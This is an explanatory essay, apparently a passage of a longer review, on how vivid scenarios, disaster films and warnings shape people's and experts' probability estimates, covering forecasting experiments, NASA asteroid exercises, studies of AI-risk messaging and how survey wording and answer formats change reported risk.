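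The volcanologists wanted to know how inaccurate ideas about volcanoes had shaped public perceptions, but they assessed only the films and did not measure what audiences believed. Readers of "The Kidnapping" became more likely to believe its false claims, some of them for at least two weeks, so filmgoers may plausibly do the same. But the story mentioned those claims in passing, and viewers who already suspect that Hollywood exaggerates may be more sceptical of a river of lava. Researchers could test this by asking people, before and after a film, how much warning volcanoes usually give and what kills most of their victims, and then how likely they think they are to die in an eruption.

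## Whether experts are affected by vivid scenarios

Most people in the studies so far had no expert knowledge of the risks they were judging. Experts may resist a dramatic story better because they can check it against facts, as volcanologists can when they pick out the errors in a volcano film. But experts can also think of more ways for the story to come true. It matters which tendency is stronger because governments and surveys, including surveys of AI researchers, rely on experts for probabilities that nobody can calculate.

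Researchers have seldom shown experts a film or given them a novel and then asked how likely the hazard it depicts is. Most of the evidence comes from studies of detailed scenarios, accounts of how an event could come about. Like fiction, a scenario can be vivid and links specific events by cause and effect. But it usually has no characters to care about and little suspense, and whoever presents it wants people to take it seriously. Experts therefore have less reason to discount a scenario than a disaster film, so these studies are better evidence about the effect of detail than about the effect of entertainment.

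### Forecasters and an invasion of Poland

The students who thought an earthquake and a flood together were more likely than a flood from any cause were not trained forecasters. Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 people at an international congress on forecasting in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts in industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work.

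One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. A second pair of questions concerned oil. The averages are geometric means:

| Outcome in 1983 | Outcome alone | Added cause | Outcome with the cause |
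|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

The conjunction rule states that an event combined with a particular cause can't be more probable than the event alone. But the forecasters' average probability estimate was more than three times as high when the scenario included the invasion as when it didn't.

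Each forecaster saw only one version of a question. As with the flood question, this between-group design rules out the misreading that *Conjunction Fallacy* considers. It also resembles an analyst's ordinary work, since someone who receives a report on one detailed scenario rarely has a shorter version to compare it with.

Training seems to help mainly when people can make that comparison. The question about heart attacks and men over 55 showed both groups of men together, and 28% of advanced students who had taken a statistics course made the error, compared with 65% of people without that training. On another problem, people with and without such training answered alike when each saw only one version. Tversky and Kahneman showed 24 physicians the conjunction errors they had made on a questionnaire. Most seemed surprised and dismayed, so they evidently knew the rule but had not noticed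 that it applied.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely a suspension would be if the Soviet Union invaded than to judge how likely both events are. Suppose a forecaster thinks an invasion has a 1% chance of happening and would lead to a suspension 40% of the time. The probability of both is 0.4%, but if he starts from 40% and lowers it to allow for the chance that no invasion happens, he may stop at 2%. The researchers think the effect was smaller for oil because a large fall in consumption already brings a price rise to mind, so mentioning the rise adds little.

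As with the flood, the group that read the shorter version may have made the mistake, perhaps by forgetting about Poland, which was then under martial law. Neither event happened in 1983, but that doesn't show which group was wrong, because an event with a 0.47% chance fails to happen more than 99% of the time.

The two averages were also only about one step apart on the answer scale, which had options at 0.1% and 0.5%. The gap of a third of a percentage point, between odds of about 1 in 700 and 1 in 200, matters more for a catastrophe than it would for most purposes.

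### Futures that add up to 158%

An expert whose probabilities for a set of competing outcomes total more than 100% has made a mistake, whatever happens later. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found this mistake among political experts, whose forecasts he had been collecting for years. He had 82,361 forecasts by 2003, according to a 2007 review of his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

Tetlock tested a technique that consultants sell to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. Clients imagine a wider range of futures than usual and write a full story about how each could happen. He had experts do this for the possible break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Econlib (2006), an economics site, reports that the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards they judged every outcome more likely, and their probabilities for Canada added up to 158%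 on average.

Support theory predicts something like this, since describing the ways an outcome could happen adds to the support for it. Tetlock's explanation is that the stories become vivid and plausible, and experts find it harder and harder to keep the other possibilities in mind.

An expert might begin with a 70% chance that Canada stays together, a 20% chance that only Quebec leaves and a 10% chance that the country breaks up further. After working through stories about each outcome, she puts them at 78%, 45% and 35%, which add up to 158%. Dividing each figure by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100%, but it would also lower the chance that Canada stays together to about 49%. That is well below her original 70%, even though the stories had made that outcome seem more likely too. Her corrected estimates would therefore still show a large shift towards a break-up.

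A survey that asked her only about a break-up would record a rise from 30% to 80%. The researchers couldn't check whether her probabilities for all the outcomes added up to 100%, so they could easily take the new figure for an informed revision.

The exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. This is weaker evidence than the impossible totals, since it depends on what happened in only two countries. Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point. If they had voted the other way, the experts who took a break-up seriously might have seemed more accurate.

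Some experts were more susceptible than others. Tetlock sorted them into "hedgehogs", who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and "foxes", who know many things. Foxes draw on varied sources and, according to Cato Unbound, are often happy to say "maybe". They were generally the better forecasters, but the scenarios misled foxes who specialised in the country concerned more than any other experts. Hedgehogs tended to scoff at strange hypotheticals, which protected them.

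Knowledge of the subject therefore did not protect the foxes and may have made things worse. A specialist on Canada knows which provinces have grievances and which depend on their neighbours, so she can turn a vague possibility into a convincing sequence of events, where an outsider would run out of ideas sooner. In ordinary forecasting, by contrast, it was the hedgehogs who did worse in their own fields than elsewhere, according to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*.

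A film might not affect Tetlock's experts in the same way. They considered many futures and supplied much of the detail themselves, whereas a film gives everyone the same story. An open-minded specialist might fill gaps in the plot with real knowledge, or she might notice an early mistake and disregard the rest.

### When an expert's estimate ought to rise

Tversky and Kahneman wrote that scenarios can be useful in forecasting because they stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set limits on its probability. But they objected to using scenarios as the main tool for estimating probabilities.

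An expert who learns of a cause they had overlooked should raise their estimate. Suppose an engineer estimates a 2% chance of a major accident over a nuclear plant's lifetime, counting only equipment failures and operator errors. He then reads a scenario in which a flood causes an accident by disabling the backup generators. He had never considered this kind of accident, and he now gives it a 3% chance. If the causes are independent, his total should rise to 1 − 0.98 × 0.97, or about 4.9%.

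But if he had already included floods in the 2%, the same scenario should not change his estimate. Researchers can't tell which case applies from his answers before and after reading it. They could find out by asking experts, before showing them a scenario, to list the causes they have considered. If experts who had already listed the scenario's cause still raised their estimates, that would suggest that the detail had swayed them, unless the scenario also gave them new evidence about that cause.

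Scenarios may do less harm when forecasters have to keep their probabilities consistent. The Good Judgment Project, a later forecasting study that Tetlock helped to lead, trained some participants in probabilistic reasoning and others in developing scenarios. According to Collins in *Better forecasting*, the scenario training taught forecasters to explore assumptions, identify what drives events, consider the best and worst cases, and make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%. Participants received less than an hour of training a year. Collins calls the project a rare exception to the general finding that training people to overcome their biases does little good, but that judgment covers both kinds of training.

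Because probabilities must add up to 100%, forecasters who raise one figure have to lower another. This forces them to ask whether the story they are considering justifies taking probability away from outcomes that nobody has described. The rule doesn't determine which outcome deserves the extra probability.

Experts may also lose their advantage when a scenario is extreme. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined forecasts of changes to national borders and similar matters, including some that experts made under hypothetical conditions. Experts' edge in accuracy grew when the forecasts assumed that Iran acquired a nuclear bomb before 2022, and disappeared when they assumed that a nuclear war occurred before then. This finding is about accuracy, not the effect of vivid detail, but it is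 a reason for caution about expert judgment in the kind of world that disaster films depict.

### Rehearsing an asteroid impact

Since 2013, NASA and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency have regularly held planetary defence exercises in which officials, scientists and emergency managers respond to an imaginary asteroid. These exercises are closer to entertainment than a sentence about Poland is, because they have plots, some with twists. NASA's *Summary Report on TTX#2* (2014) describes that year's exercise, in which spacecraft deflected most of an asteroid, but a 50-metre fragment broke off and headed for the coast of Texas.

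The 2022 exercise was more vivid. In its scenario, an asteroid exploded near Winston-Salem, North Carolina, and the organisers showed participants simulated drone images of collapsed buildings and trapped people waving for help. NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 4* (2022) reports that they also played footage of the mock towns that the United States built in Nevada in the 1950s to study blast damage. They invented a false expert, "T.X. Asteroid", who warned the public about toxic material from space. More than 200 people took part.

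The script gives participants the probability of impact, so they do not have to estimate it. In the 2014 exercise, the probability began at one in a million, reached 6% about three months later and eventually rose to 100%. Scientific American's *NASA Asteroid Threat Practice Drill Shows We’re Not Ready* reports that the organisers also told the 2022 participants the likelihood. In the 2024 exercise, the asteroid had a 72% chance of hitting the Earth in 14 years, according to NASA. An official who plans around that 72% is following the rules of the exercise and may still believe that a real impact in the next 14 years is extremely unlikely.

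The organisers of the 2024 exercise asked the roughly 95 attendees to fill in feedback forms after most parts of the exercise and again at the end. NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5* (2024) lists the statements on these forms. Of those who completed the final form, 91% agreed that they were better prepared to deal with the challenges of an asteroid threat. No statement concerned the chance of a real impact, so the forms do not measure whether the exercise changed anyone's probability judgment.

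One statement was that the scenario was "plausible and realistic", but someone could agree with it without thinking an impact likely. An astronomer might think the exercise accurately showed how a discovery would unfold and still put the chance of such a discovery this decade at 1 in 10,000.

Some opinions did change during the exercise. At first, many participants thought 14 years was plenty of time to deal with the asteroid. As they worked through the missions and budgets, they began to say it was not so long. Senior American officials also predicted that Congress would be unlikely to pay for a spacecraft to examine the asteroid until an impact was certain. Such discussions, like a satire about incompetent governments, could raise a participant's estimate of the chance of a collision by making her more pessimistic about stopping an asteroid.

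In their report on the 2024 exercise, the organisers credit Hollywood with helping to raise awareness of planetary defence since 2022, along with real asteroids and NASA's successful test of a deflection method. But in a briefing, they promised to teach participants the realities of preparedness, "unlike what has been shown in Hollywood movies", as NASA put it. Neither remark is based on a measurement of how films affected anyone's estimate.

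This would be fairly easy to measure. A week before an exercise and again a month afterwards, the organisers could ask participants how likely an asteroid more than 140 metres across is to hit the Earth in the next 50 years. They could also check whether the answers had become more accurate, since the estimate of about 9 impacts per 100,000 years implies a probability of roughly 0.45%. Emergency managers who had rehearsed a hurricane instead could serve as a control group.

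Studies should analyse astronomers and emergency managers separately. Astronomers can look up or calculate the probability, and a story gives them no reason to change it. Emergency managers may never have thought about it, so the 72% in the script could raise their answers. If all 95 people in the 2024 exercise had answered twice, the researchers would have had an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about 0.29 standard deviations of the individual changes. They would need about 200 people to detect a change of 0.2 standard deviations, and more to compare the two professions or to use a control group.

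### What Reagan wrote about *The Day After*

President Reagan was not a specialist in forecasting, but few people had more influence over whether a nuclear war happened. He watched *The Day After* at Camp David on 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before it aired. In his diary that day, he called the film "powerfully done" and very effective, and wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed" (Reagan, 1983, *Diary Entry*). He could not say whether it would help the antinuclear movement, but his own response was that the country had to "do all we can to have a deterrent" and make sure there was never a nuclear war.

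He recorded his reaction privately on the same day, which is good evidence that the film upset him and held his attention. It doesn't show that he thought nuclear war had become more likely. He gave no probability, in numbers or in words, and his conclusion fits several changes of mind. A president might want a stronger deterrent because he had come to see nuclear war as more likely, or because he had now pictured what it would do to a town in Kansas, even if he thought it just as likely as before.

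His policy doesn't help decide between these, because he supported deterrence before he saw the film. Gizmodo interprets the diary as showing that he thought the film vindicated his tough approach to the Soviet Union. If so, he became more convinced of what he already believed, as Fiske would expect. A nuclear freeze campaigner could have watched the same tape, felt just as depressed and become more certain that deterrence would fail.

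## Stories and warnings about AI

When Reagan watched *The Day After*, he knew that the missiles in it existed. Nobody has seen an AI system escape human control and kill people on a large scale, so anyone trying to picture this has to draw on what they have watched and read. Some of this is fiction, such as the *Terminator* films. Some is dramatic but factual warning, such as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), a news article about possible routes to human extinction, which also notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Some is forecasting, in which researchers tell a story about what they expect AI companies and governments to do over the next few years.

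People often mix up fictional stories about AI with warnings about its real risks. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other dangers, recalls that every early article about the group's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". Emma Hoes, a political scientist who tested the effect of news headlines about AI catastrophe, called such scenarios "sci-fi doom" in a post announcing the results, quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

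A scientist who signs a warning about AI is stating a belief, while a screenwriter chooses a killer robot to excite an audience. Under Bayes' rule, the warning may justify a higher probability of catastrophe even if the film does not. We can therefore infer little about how people respond to films from evidence about how they respond to warnings.

### Years of science fiction

In *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), Vicsek and Pinter report interviews with young adults, who could describe frightening AI futures in vivid detail, often with ideas from science fiction, but found other futures harder to picture. Vicsek and Pinter separate what people can imagine from what they expect. The availability heuristic predicts that imagination will influence expectation, but interviews alone can't show whether it does.

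These ideas have usually built up over many films and programmes. Cultivation theory, which George Gerbner and Larry Gross set out in the 1970s, holds that long exposure to media shapes people's beliefs about the world. It began as a theory about television in general, and later researchers applied it to particular genres. For example, someone who has seen hundreds of thinking machines in twenty years of watching science fiction every week may take it for granted that somebody will build one, even though no single film persuaded them.

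In February 2024, researchers tested this idea on two technologies that don't yet exist, mind uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) and terraforming (changing another planet so that people can live there). They asked 1,015 American adults how often they watched science fiction, how absorbed they felt while watching, and how likely people were to develop each technology.

Viewers who were more absorbed in what they watched thought mind uploading and terraforming were more likely. How often people watched did not predict either answer after controlling for absorption, interest in science news, and personal characteristics such as age and education. Following science and technology news was more strongly linked to both answers than absorption was. On answer scales from 0 to 3, the coefficient for following this news was 0.29 for both technologies, while the coefficient for absorption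 was 0.09 for mind uploading and 0.16 for terraforming.

The absorption result is hard to interpret because the researchers gave the lowest score to people who rarely watched science fiction, without asking how absorbed they felt. A high score therefore partly means that someone watches the genre at all.

Self-selection is another problem. The researchers doubted that many people have views on mind uploading strong enough to determine what they watch. But a fascination with technology could lead people both to become absorbed in science fiction and to expect ambitious projects to succeed. Controlling for interest in science news removes some of this confounding, but probably not all of it.

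The survey also concerned whether a technology will arrive, which is only part of the probability of a catastrophe:

P(AI catastrophe) = P(people build a sufficiently powerful AI) × P(catastrophe, if they do)

Someone might begin by giving powerful AI a 50% chance of being built and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is, which makes the overall chance of catastrophe 5%. Years of science fiction could raise the first estimate to 80%. But if the humans in those stories usually defeat the machines, the second might fall to 5%, making the overall chance 4%. Cultivation would then have made powerful AI seem more likely and an AI catastrophe less likely. Findings on attitudes to technology are also mixed. Young and Carpenter found in 2018 that people who watched more science fiction had more reservations about robotics, while Brewer and colleagues found in 2022 that they were more supportive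 of AI.

No published experiment appears to have shown people an AI film, series or documentary and then asked them how likely an AI catastrophe is. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch a single film, although they could not do the same with twenty years of television.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* offers some evidence from shorter stories. It compares accounts of people harmed by AI. The most compelling was an invented story about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, while the others came from news reports. People evidently don't dismiss a story just because it hasn't happened. But a nerve agent may be more horrifying than the other harms, and people can find a story compelling without thinking it likely.

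### Headlines about catastrophe

Critics of dramatic warnings about AI often worry that the warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid stories and thought experiments make advanced AI easy to discuss, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, recording their hypotheses in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 from the United States and 1,500 from the United Kingdom. The third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

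Participants were randomly assigned to read about the catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits of AI, or to a control group that read nothing. Those in the first three groups saw five news headlines, each with a short introduction. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would read about different subjects in similar prose. The experiments tested the effect of news warnings rather than stories, since the headlines had no characters or plot for readers to become absorbed in.

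In February, participants rated how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" various problems. This wording mixes two judgments, since someone might think AI could wipe out humanity but almost certainly won't. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem. In the later experiments, they also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed the average ratings:

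| Judgment | February (1–5 scale) | May (1–10 scale) | June (1–5 scale) | June (1–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophes | +0.28 | – | +0.25 | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | +0.18 | – | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | – | +0.36 | – | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | – | −0.42 | – | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of comparisons, only three changes remained significant: both increases in AI's judged capability to cause catastrophes on the five-point scale, and the February increase in its judged capability to cause present harms. Concern about present harms therefore did not consistently fall. The best evidence for distraction was a drop of 0.42 in the judged impact of present harms, but it was not quite significant and did not recur in June.

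The article's main text gives effects on likelihood and impact only for present harms. The finding that the headlines made catastrophe seem a greater risk is based on the capability question, so it is weaker evidence about probability judgments than it may appear.

In June, participants thought catastrophes less likely than present harms but rated their impact about the same. This is strange if a catastrophe could kill everyone. People may have rated the impact of job losses and misinformation so high that the scale left little room to rate catastrophes higher. Or they may have rated the impact of catastrophes lower because they didn't expect them to happen, although they were asked to assume that the catastrophes would happen.

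Even if individuals can worry about both AI catastrophe and present harms, governments may neglect the present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that the experiments do not establish how warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For example, a minister who is equally worried about extinction and biased hiring software might have time to pass only one law.

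### Percentages before and after a warning

In December 2022, Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce threats to humanity's survival, studied 500 American and Dutch participants in ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, read a news article or watched a video about the danger, and then estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

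A person whose estimate rises from 13.5% to 20.3% has multiplied the odds by about 1.6, which could be a sensible response to learning that well-informed people are worried.

But Georgiadis had no control group. Participants also answered the same question twice in one sitting, with a warning in between, so they could easily guess how their answers were expected to change. The study therefore shows that answers rose after the warnings, but not how much of the rise the warnings caused or how long it lasted.

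The Observatory also counted how many people had become more aware of the risk. It counted anyone whose percentage went up as more aware, and treated the item as having had no effect on everyone else, including people whose percentage fell. Suppose 20% of people raise their answers at random and another 20% lower them. By this method, the item would have raised awareness in 20% of its audience, although the average had not changed.

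AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a poll in which Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one of eleven short arguments, and then answered again. Overall, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. The arguments about danger raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points.

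The eleventh argument was a control, which said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants found it more compelling than most of the real arguments. It ranked lower at raising their estimates, but still above two of the real arguments. Ratings of how compelling a warning is may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on probability judgments. This is also a reason for caution about the nerve agent story.

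In an earlier round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Only 7 people raised their estimates, while 21 lowered them and 12 did not change them. Support theory would predict this result if the counterarguments made people think of ways humanity might survive.

The rise of 1.3 points is much smaller than the Observatory's 6.8. Full news items may persuade people more than short arguments do, but the two studies also differed in their questions and participants, so the comparison can't show how much the drama of the news items contributed.

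The Existential Risk Observatory repeated its study with 350 Americans in April 2023 and added a rating of concern from 0 to 10. According to its *AI x-risk in the news*, a Fox News video raised the average probability estimate by about 8 percentage points but concern by only 0.7, while a *Time* article by Barten and Yampolskiy raised the estimate by about 4 percentage points and concern by 1.3. But only 50 people saw each item, and a few of them could have produced much of the change. If 5 of the 50 went from 10% to 90%, the average would rise by 8 percentage points even if nobody else changed their estimate.

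People at a live event in March 2026 also gave higher estimates afterwards. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched 89 audience members' answers from before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

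The audience was clearly self-selected, since they put the chance at about one in two before the talk began. There was again no control group, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll.

The differences within the audience are more informative. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimates, and 2 lowered them. We would expect this if the arguments were new to the newcomers and the experts had already taken them into account. But newcomers might also be easier to sway with a confident speech, and ten experts are too few to support a general claim.

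### Tone and content

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford, compares versions of the same warning to test whether a frightening tone makes a difference. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One focused only on the dangers, another emphasised promising ways to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

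Johanna asked participants to rate the risk and to estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe within five years and within ten. On every question about existential risk, the fearful article raised answers the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Of those who read the fearful article, 9% gave the risk the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group.

This is better evidence than the before-and-after studies that a dramatic warning raises probability judgments, because Johanna had a control group and asked about likelihood. Readers found the fearful article less credible, even though it was factual. This discounting weakened the article's effect but did not cancel the effect of fear.

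The articles differed in information as well as tone, though. A reader who learns about promising safety work has a good reason to give a lower estimate. The experiment can't separate the effect of that information from the effect of the hopeful mood. Johanna also asks readers to treat the results with caution, because she tested many things without firm hypotheses.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came closer to changing only the wording. They edited articles about AI into two versions, one using human terms, such as how a system "thinks", and one describing the same thing in technical terms. The wording made little or no difference to the views of the 718 people who read these articles. After reading unedited articles about severe dangers from AI, another 97 people viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had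 less confidence in safety testing.

This suggests that a warning's claims matter more than its style, but using human terms is only one way to make a text vivid. The result for people's fear of losing control of AI, the measure closest to a judgment about catastrophe, was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues also asked different questions on that subject before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to interpret.

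### Forecasts written as stories

A narrative forecast has a plot like fiction, but its writers mean it as a guide to the future. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. It describes rapid progress in AI and has two endings. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and called the result a "best guess". According to a comment on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, the team's top priority is to be correct and its second is to engage a wide audience.

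Readers have reason to treat *AI 2027*, unlike *Terminator*, as evidence of what some informed forecasters expect. But by the conjunction rule, the exact course of events in *AI 2027* is far less probable than a catastrophe by any route. Readers who accept the whole story may overlook this difference, and others may reject the general warning because they notice one unlikely detail.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people underestimate exponential growth, so AI scenarios built on it seem unrealistic and are easy to dismiss. They also think that films about killer robots make an AI takeover seem like a supervillain's plot. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and they test neither claim. They did test messages on 1,063 people, and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise them, while risks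 to jobs and children had the most. This result concerns people's willingness to act, not how probable they think the risks are.

Trippenbach and colleagues consider *The Day After* an exception among films about existential threats because it changed opinion. They suggest that it did so because people remembered Hiroshima and the cities bombed in the Second World War. Those memories might explain why viewers could imagine a nuclear war so readily, but not why they would judge one more likely, and there is little evidence that they did.

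The closest thing to a randomised test of a narrative forecast is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly gave each one of four readings: a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, either of two other warnings, or a news article that did not mention existential risk. The experts became slightly more concerned on average, but neither this change nor the differences between readings were statistically significant.

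Field asked the experts how much they agreed with statements such as that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated", but did not ask how probable a catastrophe was. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. With groups that small, the study would often have missed differences smaller than about 0.85 standard deviations, and an effect of that size would be very large for a short text. When asked what was wrong with the reading, one expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". The story form seems to have given at least that reader a reason to discount the argument.

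Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that included only a date for the arrival of transformative AI, between 2026 and 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried about their jobs but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). To isolate the effect of storytelling, researchers could give one group *AI 2027* and another a plain list of the same predictions and dates, then ask both how likely a catastrophe is.

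They would also need a control group that does something equally engaging. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments with such a group. Participants used an AI tool to imagine a policy problem affecting them personally, read an expert's account of the problem, or used the same tool to imagine something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The policies concerned science funding and satellite security, and the researchers measured attitudes and how close the problem felt. The same design would suit a forecast about AI.

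*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot experiment with 42 people from a chat group connected to LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk. About half read about a hypothetical national crisis caused by AI, and everyone estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. Those who had read the scenario may have expected more cooperation, but the sample was too small to establish this. If the effect is real, a frightening forecast could make a crisis seem more likely while also making people more confident that governments would keep it from becoming a catastrophe.

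## What this means for surveys of AI risk concern

Pollsters who ask about "the risk from AI" may be measuring several different beliefs, because someone can expect AI to cause a crisis and still trust governments to contain it. Polls often measure concern. In September 2026, 73% of Americans were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

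Such a figure measures concern, but it is easily misread as a measure of belief about probability. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) describes the 73% who were concerned as believing there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Most of them presumably do, but some of the 25% who were not concerned may believe it too, and think the risk too small or too distant to worry about.

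The 73% may also disagree widely about the probability. A woman who puts it at 1% might be very concerned because everyone would die, while a man who puts it at 30% might not be, because he expects the catastrophe to happen long after his own death. The question gives no date, and an AI system could threaten human survival even if people managed to stop it. If a film made the danger more vivid, the 73% could rise without anyone thinking the danger more likely.

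### What the wording leaves open

Roser mainly examines how Americans feel about AI in general. He compares five surveys from 2026, all of random samples of adults. The table also includes a figure on harm from Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* and the results from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*.

| Survey | Negative answer | Positive answer |
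|---|---|---|
| Pew | More concerned than excited: 52% | More excited than concerned: 9% |
| Gallup and Bentley University | More harm than good: nearly 40% | More good than harm: 9% |
| Quinnipiac (March) | More harm than good: 55% | More good than harm: 34% |
| Annenberg | Negative impact on the US over ten years: 42% | Positive impact: 17% |
| Ipsos | Extremely bad for society: 17% | Extremely good for society: 2% |

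Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every survey, so that result doesn't depend on one choice of words. Wording does affect the share of positive answers, which is 34% in Quinnipiac's survey and 9% in Pew's, partly because Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. None of these five questions is about catastrophe, so a person who dislikes AI because it may take her job would give the negative answer to all of them.

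When pollsters do ask how likely a catastrophe is, they tend to offer answers in words instead of numbers. Public First questioned 2,064 American adults for *Politico* in September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. But "moderate risk" has no fixed probability. People might use it for both a 30% chance of catching a cold and a 1% chance that everyone dies.

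In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters said AI was likely to make humanity extinct. "Likely" is vague, but it is clearer than the title's "could", which is a much weaker claim. Almost anyone who gives extinction a probability above zero can agree that it could happen.

Adding a condition changes the question again. Half of Americans consider serious harm to humanity very likely if companies develop advanced AI "without proper safeguards", according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). Suppose a man thinks harm is 90% likely without safeguards and 5% likely with them, and sees a 20% chance that companies will go ahead without them. His overall probability is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5%, or 22%. He would answer "very likely" to the institute's question and "unlikely" to one without the condition.

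A question can also leave out AI altogether. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. Comparing this with Quinnipiac's result doesn't show that people fear AI more than technology as a whole, because Quinnipiac asked only whether AI could potentially threaten humanity, while YouGov asked how concerned people were that a technology would end it. Quinnipiac also polled people soon after warnings about rogue AI agents.

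### How the answer format changes small probabilities

Asking for a number avoids the vagueness of words like "moderate" and "likely", but the answer then depends on the form in which the survey asks for a probability (the elicitation format).

People respond differently to the same probability depending on how it is written. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, a 2023 review, explains that a 5% chance generally seems less risky than "1 in 20". The format might also affect the probabilities people give in surveys. If 1% feels smaller than "1 in 100", someone trying to express a given level of worry will choose a higher probability when answering in percentages. Percentages are also awkward for rare events. A person who thinks a disaster has a 1 in 100,000 chance has to write 0.001%, and may settle for 1%, which is a thousand times as high.

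The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger difference than this would suggest. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's tournament, in which specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records, estimated the chance of various threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and four months of discussion did little to change either group's views. The institute also asked 912 college graduates for their estimates as percentages. In a follow-up, it asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X", after showing them ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

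| Group and format | Median for human extinction by 2100 | Median for extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, percentages | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, percentages | 1% | 0.38% |
| College graduates, percentages | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, "1 in X" with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The graduates' median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause was 750,000 times as high in percentages as in the other format. For extinction caused by AI, it was 600,000 times as high. No film in the earlier studies had an effect anywhere near as large.

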